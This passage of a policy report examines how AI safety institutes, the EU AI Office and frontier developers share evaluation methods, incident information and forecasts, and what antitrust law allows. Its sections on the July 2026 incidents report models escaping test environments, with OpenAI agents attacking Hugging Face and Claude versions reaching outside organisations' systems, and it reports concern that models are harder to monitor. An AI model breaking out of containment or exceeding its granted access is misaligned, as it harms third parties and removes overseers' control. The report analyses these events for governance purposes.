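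Several organisations then changed their procedures or began reviewing them. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, applied the lessons of the accident and resumed most work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised to review its procedures for third-party tests.

Later that month, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during training and evaluation. They range from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. AISI's accident was probably only one influence on the practices, since NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May and several developers had reported similar events.

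### The network's joint tests

The institutes compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also has legal powers over developers.

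In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Small differences in the institutes' methods affected the results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and human checks showed that the reliability of the AI graders did too. The teams concluded that they needed translations suited to local culture, not just literal ones, and clearer instructions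 for human graders.

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests of hacking. The teams used tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on problems of method than on the scores, which was sensible because an agent's score depends on many settings that testers choose.

The number of attempts a team allows can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%. A team that allows ten and counts any success will report about 97%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Both results are correct, but a minister who reads both reports could think they describe different models.

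Even when the settings match, a difference in results can be due to chance. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The clean split between the Astra models and Sol on Zero Energy is much harder to attribute to chance. Institutes that want comparable results therefore need to agree on attempts, budgets and tools, and to report how many times they ran the test.

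The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that interest from other governments grew after AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security.

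### How much institutes should tell each other

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that an institute should share information by default if it contains no company secrets and if leaking it could neither help someone build more capable AI nor threaten national security.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |
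|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software such as Inspect | Detailed test methods | Results on models before release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Early research results | Access to those models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts and risk estimates | Developers' technical secrets |
| Lessons on running an institute | Results on models after release | Reports of cyber incidents at developers |

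The case for sharing is strongest for the first column. Institutes with small budgets avoid building the same software twice, and developers don't have to meet different expectations in every country. Common standards also give companies less reason to move to wherever the tests are weakest. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes much further, suggesting that the network could grow into an international agency that monitors whether countries keep to agreed safeguards.

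The network's exercises suggest that sharing what is in the first column is not enough. Teams can share software and broad standards and still get different scores because their prompts, attempts and grading differ. Those details belong to the second column, where Thurnherr worries that a leaked elicitation method could help a criminal. The network partly avoided this problem by using openly available models and public tasks. Institutes could keep doing that to agree on methods, and share their most sensitive elicitation techniques only in exchanges between two countries.

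Britain and the US jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In July 2026 they tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it trailed the leading American models. The o1 test required much more trust because it involved an American company's unreleased product.

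Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute relying on the same method, with the same faults. If ten institutes had copied Zero Energy, the router error would have given all their models the same head start, though one of the ten might have spotted the error. The institutes could reduce the risk of shared faults and still catch each other's mistakes by building at least some tests separately and letting each other inspect their ranges.

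The risk of losing developers' trust is a more serious objection while access remains voluntary, because a company can stop sending models if it fears its test results will reach ten governments and perhaps its foreign competitors. But the interruption in September 2026 reportedly began with the US government, and better confidentiality at AISI might not have prevented it. CAISI's official duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and, as NIST puts it, ensuring US dominance of international standards. Those duties don't rule out cooperation, but they give other members reason to wonder whose interests a proposed common standard would serve.

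Sharing sensitive results only between close allies would address many of these objections, but countries such as Kenya would then get only the software, the standards and whatever the larger institutes choose to publish. If AISI and CAISI tested a model before its release and found that its safeguards failed in Kiswahili, Kenya's institute might not hear about it until people in Kenya were already using the model.

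## The EU AI Office as knowledge pool and enforcer

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and it represents the European Union in the international network. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. The Office is also tasked with helping developers, researchers and regulators learn from each other, but a developer that tells it about a failed test is giving that information to a body that could open a case against the developer.

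### A principle nobody can break

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". By default, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are models that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act.

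*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists cooperation among the ten principles that open its safety chapter. Signatories recognise that assessing systemic risk takes a lot of time and money, and that sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure would save some of both. They also recognise that cooperation may involve agreements to share risk information, as long as these protect sensitive material proportionately and comply with EU law, and that it is important to work with the AI Office to bring providers, researchers and regulators together.

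Signatories "recognise" the cooperation principle but do not promise to act on it, so a company that never shares a test has not broken the principle. In the Code's numbered measures, by contrast, they promise that they "will" do things such as evaluate a model or write a report. An employee who wants to share a test can still use the principle to show nervous company lawyers that EU officials approve of the idea. But it gives no protection from competition law, which any sharing agreement must also follow.

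The principle also doesn't settle who pays. Rivals have no duty to compensate a provider that builds an expensive test suite and gives it away, so the free-rider problem remains. Smaller firms do get some help, but it comes from the regulator rather than from larger competitors with finished tests. They can write less detailed model reports, the Office may exempt them from some reporting, and they can ask the Office for support or resources when they arrange access for outside evaluators.

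The strongest incentive to pool methods comes from another part of the Code, in which signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". A provider cannot be sure it meets this standard if the best methods are secret, and the Office cannot judge unless it has seen a good number of them. Sharing a better test could therefore raise the standard for everyone. The market leader might like that because its rivals would have to spend money to catch up, while a provider with weak tests has an interest in keeping the standard from rising.

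### What reaches the Office

Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory sends the Office a model report. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods. The signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. It also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

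Rival companies almost never see this much of each other's work. An official who reads several companies' reports can see, for example, that one model scored lower on a hacking test mainly because its developer allowed it fewer attempts, which might not be clear from the published scores. The official could also notice that one company had already fixed a fault in a test that others were still using.

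After a model is released, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train their models on an evaluator's questions or the answers without permission, which addresses one of the main reasons for keeping questions secret. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on security and responsible disclosure, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with embedded evaluators give deeper access to the companies, but some of them leave the developer more control over what is published.

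A provider can avoid giving this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same risk, but it must justify the comparison in its report. In principle, this rewards knowledge about comparable models. In practice, providers will probably compare new models mostly with their own older ones, because a convincing comparison with a rival's model would require evidence that the rival normally keeps private.

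Other measures make each company look beyond its own models. When signatories list the risks of a new model, they must consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They must also consider relevant information sent to them or published by the AI Office, its Scientific Panel or an initiative the Office has endorsed, such as the international network of institutes. This is the closest the Code comes to a working knowledge pool. If the Office learned from one model report that a common test was faulty, it could warn every signatory, and each would have to consider the warning. But the measure does not oblige the Office to send anything.

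Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the Office may do with the reports. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A permanent library of companies' private question sets would be hard to reconcile with the deletion rule. A written lesson with the company's name and identifying details removed would be much easier to keep and share, though Office staff would have to write it and decide whether competitors could still guess which company it came from.

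CSET pointed out in 2025 that the public would see little of this material. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An academic who wants to improve a company's test therefore usually can't get the details from the company's report to the Office.

### Averaging three secret forecasts

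Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory estimates, for each systemic risk for which it has set danger tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. It may also draw on combined forecasts produced with other providers.

With a combined forecast, a company would see when its own estimate was far from the others, and everyone could be warned if several companies expected to reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. But a company's forecast also gives clues about its product plans, so the companies need a way to learn the average without showing each other their numbers.

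In an invented example, providers A, B and C agree on a threshold, such as a model that can complete a particular hacking test unaided. Each estimates its chance of having such a model within 12 months. A's estimate is 20%, B's is 50% and C's is 80%. Each provider splits its estimate into three random parts, some of them negative, that add up to the original. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

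| Invented numbers | Forecast | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 20 | 45 | −31 | 6 |
| From B | 50 | −12 | 27 | 35 |
| From C | 80 | 18 | 71 | −9 |
| Total | 150 | 51 | 67 | 32 |

Each provider then announces only the total of the parts it holds. The three totals, 51, 67 and 32, add up to 150, so the average forecast is 50%. A has seen only the number −12 from B. If B picked its parts at random from a wide enough range, A can infer almost nothing about B's forecast from that number.

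The average still reveals something about individual forecasts. C knows that its own forecast was 80%, so the other two must add up to 70%, which means that neither is above 70% and that C is ahead of both. If A and C share their forecasts with each other, they can work out B's exactly. If only B changes its estimate the following quarter, the others can calculate the change from the new average. Having more participants would reduce these leaks, as would having everyone update at once. Publishing the median instead would be worse, because with three providers the median is one company's exact forecast.

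The AI Office could add up these estimates more easily, because signatories already have to give it the unredacted frameworks that contain them within five business days of confirming the frameworks. It could then share only a rounded average, which would reveal less than the exact total. The splitting method hides each provider's estimate from other providers but not from the regulator.

Agreeing on what to forecast is harder than averaging the forecasts. The Code lets each signatory define its own tiers, so the "next tier" might mean help with a simple attack at one company and a fully automated attack at another. An average of those forecasts would be meaningless. The providers would first have to agree on a common threshold and how to test for it. The principle encourages this kind of cooperation but doesn't require it, and no group of signatories is publicly known to have produced a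 combined forecast yet.

### What has come back to the providers

Two groups could turn the Office's information into something providers can use. One is the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Its official purpose is to help everyone apply the Code consistently. It met on 27 March 2026, but the Commission's page on the Code mentions no shared test, dataset or tool produced by it. The Taskforce could still be useful without building tests, for example by agreeing on what a model report should record about elicitation, because reports that record the same settings are easier to compare.

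The other is the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission appointed them in June to advise on enforcement, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve for two years, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The members listed in the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, co-founders of the evaluators Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Some of the people who know most about how companies test their models are therefore advising the regulator.

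The Panel also has some formal influence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of members can alert the Office to a risky model, which allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. If a third of the members agree, the Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

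On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed self-improving AI and whether models are becoming harder to monitor. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The Panel could compare these incidents and ask what the testers had in common, whereas a company that knew only about its own might think it had been unlucky.

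Some of this information has reached a wider group. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office briefed its Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also received a technology briefing that month, and the Panel's leaders met both groups. These meetings help officials and advisers reach a shared general understanding, but an engineer building a test needs more detail than a briefing is likely to contain.

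The AI Office may be sharing lessons with providers in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Office has been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Officials who have read one company's report can ask the next company better questions, much as METR's staff can reuse a method from one developer at another, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to know whether they do. There is good evidence that the Office receives safety information, but no public example yet of it passing a test or elicitation method from one provider to others.

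### The incidents of July

In July 2026 the Office had to deal with two serious accidents that happened during safety testing. In the first, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two models had generated more than 700 agents, which worked together on the attack.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records of more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that had left the models connected to the internet. It said Claude had not escaped or deliberately tried to.

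Other developers can guard against the first case by strengthening their test environments against a model that tries to get out, and against the second by checking who is responsible for the internet connection, which takes far less work. A developer can also have an incident in its records for some time without noticing it. Anthropic found its three only by searching a very large number of old tests.

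OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the hacks before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials who confirmed this on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, and expected the companies to report more. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
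|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm that both companies have briefed the Commission |
| 2 August | The Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel meets to discuss loss of control |
| 6 November | The Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the two companies' replies |
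| December, or January 2027 | The Commission reportedly plans to open formal proceedings |

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. An analysis on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

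There were two sets of questions. According to Mondaq, one covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. A company that ignores the questions or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales.

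### Why the voluntary answers fell short

By October the Office had decided that it needed more from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient before it sent its formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not independently confirmed this, and neither account describes what was missing. The documents may have been evasive, or they may have addressed questions that officials no longer cared about.

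Virkkunen gave a fuller explanation in November. According to ECO, she said companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It had therefore asked how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and whether their newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

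She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is a harder problem than secrecy, because a legal demand can't make a company hand over a record it never made. Samwald and colleagues warned in the Code that the information behind an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices. Fines could still help in the longer run if they persuade companies to keep better logs and search them sooner.

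The questions about monitoring and changed practices are most likely to produce knowledge that other developers can use. If two companies independently found that their models had become harder to monitor, other developers would want to know what the testers saw and tried. The number of incidents is more useful for enforcement. The Office asked both kinds of question in the same exchange, and the companies had to answer knowing that a formal case might follow.

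Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the Commission first asked about the incidents in October. Virkkunen said the more specific questions came in early November, so there were probably at least two rounds. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* gives the date of the replies. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company.

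### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the law even covers rogue models that escape from a test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, think the law has a gap. In Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, they complain that it leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments, and they want to change it.

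The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. Another official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would take effect if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

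The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attack was on a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which seems to mean something a company does deliberately. The Commission's better argument is Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. That duty would be much weaker if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources hint at a case of this kind, based on a failure to assess risk during internal research.

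The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to a provider with a model on the market, and covers risks that development leaves in that model. It would then matter which models took part in the tests and when. Anthropic had made Mythos 5, one of the versions involved, available to a limited number of partners. Lawyers could dispute whether this put it on the EU market, and whether the tests came before or after. Signatories to the Code acknowledge more clearly that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Code is a voluntary aid to compliance and cannot extend the law.

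The Commission's position seems defensible for accidents that reach outsiders. Oddly, though, if two companies ran the same careless test, the Act would apply only to the one whose model got out. The other company would have had a near miss. Near misses are often the best source of lessons because they are more common than disasters and nobody has been hurt. On the Commission's reading, the Office would have little power to demand information about near misses while the model was still in testing, so it would depend on companies to volunteer it.

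### One office, two jobs

The best argument for having the Office both pool knowledge and enforce the rules is that it had little access when it relied on goodwill. In May 2026, before the Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Mythos without reaching agreement on access. According to Boursorama, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Mythos only after months of negotiation. Enforcement powers might not have solved this completely, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad, but they do mean that access no longer depends on which company is more forthcoming.

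The powers could also make the Office a better tester. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can ask for any level of access that a provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The Office could therefore test a company's model without revealing the questions to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate similar points between themselves.

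Compulsion also deals with free riders, which could avoid awkward questions under a purely voluntary system by not taking part. The companies that skipped the Office's informal dialogues in 2025 and 2026 received formal requests about copyright and training data instead. If the Office treats safety questions the same way, a developer will gain little by being less open than its rivals.

Finally, the Office has few experts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Splitting a team of 40 in two would separate the people who enforce rules about the tests from those who understand them. An open letter described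 by Uuk calls for more capacity to check providers' declarations about themselves, which requires the same experts.

Outside experts can fill only part of the gap. Before appointing one to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which know the leading models unusually well because they work inside the companies, would have to explain those relationships. The rule guards against a real conflict of interest and does not automatically exclude them, but it makes the most experienced candidates harder to appoint. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler.

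The case for separation starts with the size of the fines. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion. If voluntarily reporting a near miss raised the risk of such a fine by just one percentage point, the expected cost would be €12 million. In return, the company might one day learn something useful from a competitor. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to report only what the law requires. The Code says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that is not a promise that the Office won't use the report as evidence.

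The rules on case files make the problem worse. Once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, including documents from competitors. They may not share what they read with the company itself, and can use it only for the case and related proceedings. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but any competitor that voluntarily supplied documents for the proceedings counts as having agreed to this access. A test that a company shares in an ordinary dialogue does not automatically enter such a file, but a careful lawyer would want that in writing before the company shared its best test.

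The events of 2026 don't settle which argument is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic came forward in July, before the Office could fine anyone, which suggests threats are not always necessary, but they knew its powers were only days away. Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". This fits the view that companies talk more freely when they don't fear a penalty, although a lawyer for providers might be expected to prefer that period. The later gaps in the companies' reports could reflect caution, poor records, or both.

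The Office could reduce the conflict by dividing the information it receives, without splitting the Office itself. Incidents that hurt someone would stay with the enforcers, because the law already requires companies to report them and the victims have a claim to an investigation. Evaluation methods, test faults and near misses could go to a small separate team that is not allowed to pass documents to enforcement staff, as in some aviation safety schemes. The enforcers would lose little, since a better way of eliciting a model's hacking skills isn't evidence that anyone broke the law. Neither the Taskforce nor the Panel would be suitable for this job, because the Office chairs the Taskforce and the Panel can trigger an investigation.

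A company might send damaging facts to the protected team to keep enforcers from using them. The protection should therefore cover only the document the company volunteers, not the events it describes. If a company told the team that a model had nearly escaped, the Office could not use that message in a case, but enforcement staff who learned of the event another way could still demand the original logs, provided the Act covers the test. The team would also need a deadline for sending lessons back to the companies, because firms that contribute for a year and hear nothing will probably stop.

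## The request for an antitrust waiver in 2026

Antitrust law limits what competing developers may tell each other and agree to do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made those limits a public issue by suggesting that the US government waive them for some cooperation between AI companies. The debate that followed was mostly about slowing AI development, but it also matters for evaluations, because a plan to slow down needs a test to trigger it, and because lawyers who fear a lawsuit over a slowdown may also advise against sharing tests.

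### Six days in September

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

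Coordination between developers raised the antitrust problem. Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging", and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote about proceeding "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Descriptions of the request differ. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver for comparing hacking tests would change little, but one for discussing how fast to build new models would affect the main thing these companies compete on.

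Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call for a slower pace the same day. But on 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Lehane compared this to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other with safety. OpenAI was in effect saying that safety cooperation needs no waiver, but it did not say whether a binding agreement to slow down would need one.

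Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objected that same day. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business, a moat is anything that stops competitors from taking a company's customers. New safety rules would probably cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, and so would protect the established companies from newcomers. An exemption could then let those companies compete less hard with each other.

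The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information so that it covers threats from AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern, and said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a narrow waiver for safety conversations.

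Since then, neither agency is publicly known to have issued new guidance on cooperation between AI developers or a review letter approving a particular plan. The Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI on 3 December, but it concerns how corporations use AI and comply with existing law, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Amodei has meanwhile put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines principles, but no draft bill, for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace development.

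### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A company that decides on its own to slow down has not made an agreement, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy.

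Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good, because judges have seen so many similar agreements cause harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as examples.

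Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendants then have to show that the agreement helps competition, for example by producing a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

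Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to a restriction among competitors that would normally be illegal per se. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, because teams cannot play without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would find it hard to use this argument for an agreed slowdown, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

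Exchanging information can also break the law, even if the companies don't agree on how to use it. If rivals know each other's future prices or product plans, they can stop competing without discussing it. Courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, so their legality depends heavily on what the companies share and why.

### Six acts, from a bug report to a pause

No court is known to have ruled on cooperation in AI safety testing, so any ranking of the legal risks is a judgement based on general antitrust law.

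| Act | How it could harm competition | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Members might keep a fix from outsiders | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Pooling test questions | A common test might shut out some developers | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Cross-testing public models | The companies might agree to hide bad results | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Cross-testing unreleased models | Each company learns the other's abilities and plans early | Rule of reason, moderate risk |
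| Revealing release dates | Each company can relax once it knows when the others will launch | Rule of reason with little benefit to weigh, high risk |
| Agreeing to pause | Customers get fewer products, or get them later | Possibly illegal per se, highest risk |

Vulnerabilities are the safest information to share because the US government has already approved of sharing something very similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategy. A jailbreak report fits that description well. The main risk is in excluding outsiders. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, cites an argument that Anthropic's Glasswing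 programme could break Section 1 because only its members got the powerful model it relied on. Developers can reduce this risk by giving outsiders the fix, even if they withhold the details of the attack.

Companies that pool test questions can test their models better without limiting what any of them can sell. Pooling becomes riskier if the companies make passing the test a condition for entering the market. Suppose three developers that run their models only on their own servers write a standard that no model can pass without continuous monitoring of its users. A developer that lets people download its model would fail no matter how well the model behaved. aicentral warns more generally that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model passes. The companies could avoid most of this problem by sharing the questions and letting each developer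 decide what to do with its own score.

Developers who test each other's public models learn little that a paying customer could not. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and publishing the results probably made the exercise legally safer and more useful. If they had agreed to keep each other's worst results secret, customers would have lost information they needed to choose between the products.

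For an unreleased model, however, Felstead points out that access alone may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. Even if the test finds a real danger, a plaintiff could argue that a less restrictive arrangement was available, such as having an independent evaluator run the rival's test. Companies that test each other's models directly could use staff who have no part in product decisions and bar them from discussing the model with colleagues who do.

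Sharing release dates is hard to defend because a company can usually share its tests without them. Suppose company A wants four more months for safety testing but plans to launch in March because it expects company B to launch in April. If B reveals that its model won't be ready until September, A can take the four months and lose few customers. A safety researcher would welcome that result, but an antitrust lawyer would see two competitors easing the pressure on each other while customers wait. No choice of wording can remove this conflict, because both would be describing the same event. If companies need a date to coordinate a security fix, they can share it only with the people making the fix and leave out the rest of the launch plan.

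### How a failed test could stop a rival

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* describes how developers could respond together when a test uncovers a dangerous ability. A developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing it and tell the other developers. The others would then pause work on similar models while the danger was investigated and precautions were put in place. Developers would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

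Suppose developer A's model fails a test for unaided hacking, and A sends the result to developers B and C. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and A could send an identical message in each. The legal risk depends on what B and C have promised to do when they receive it.

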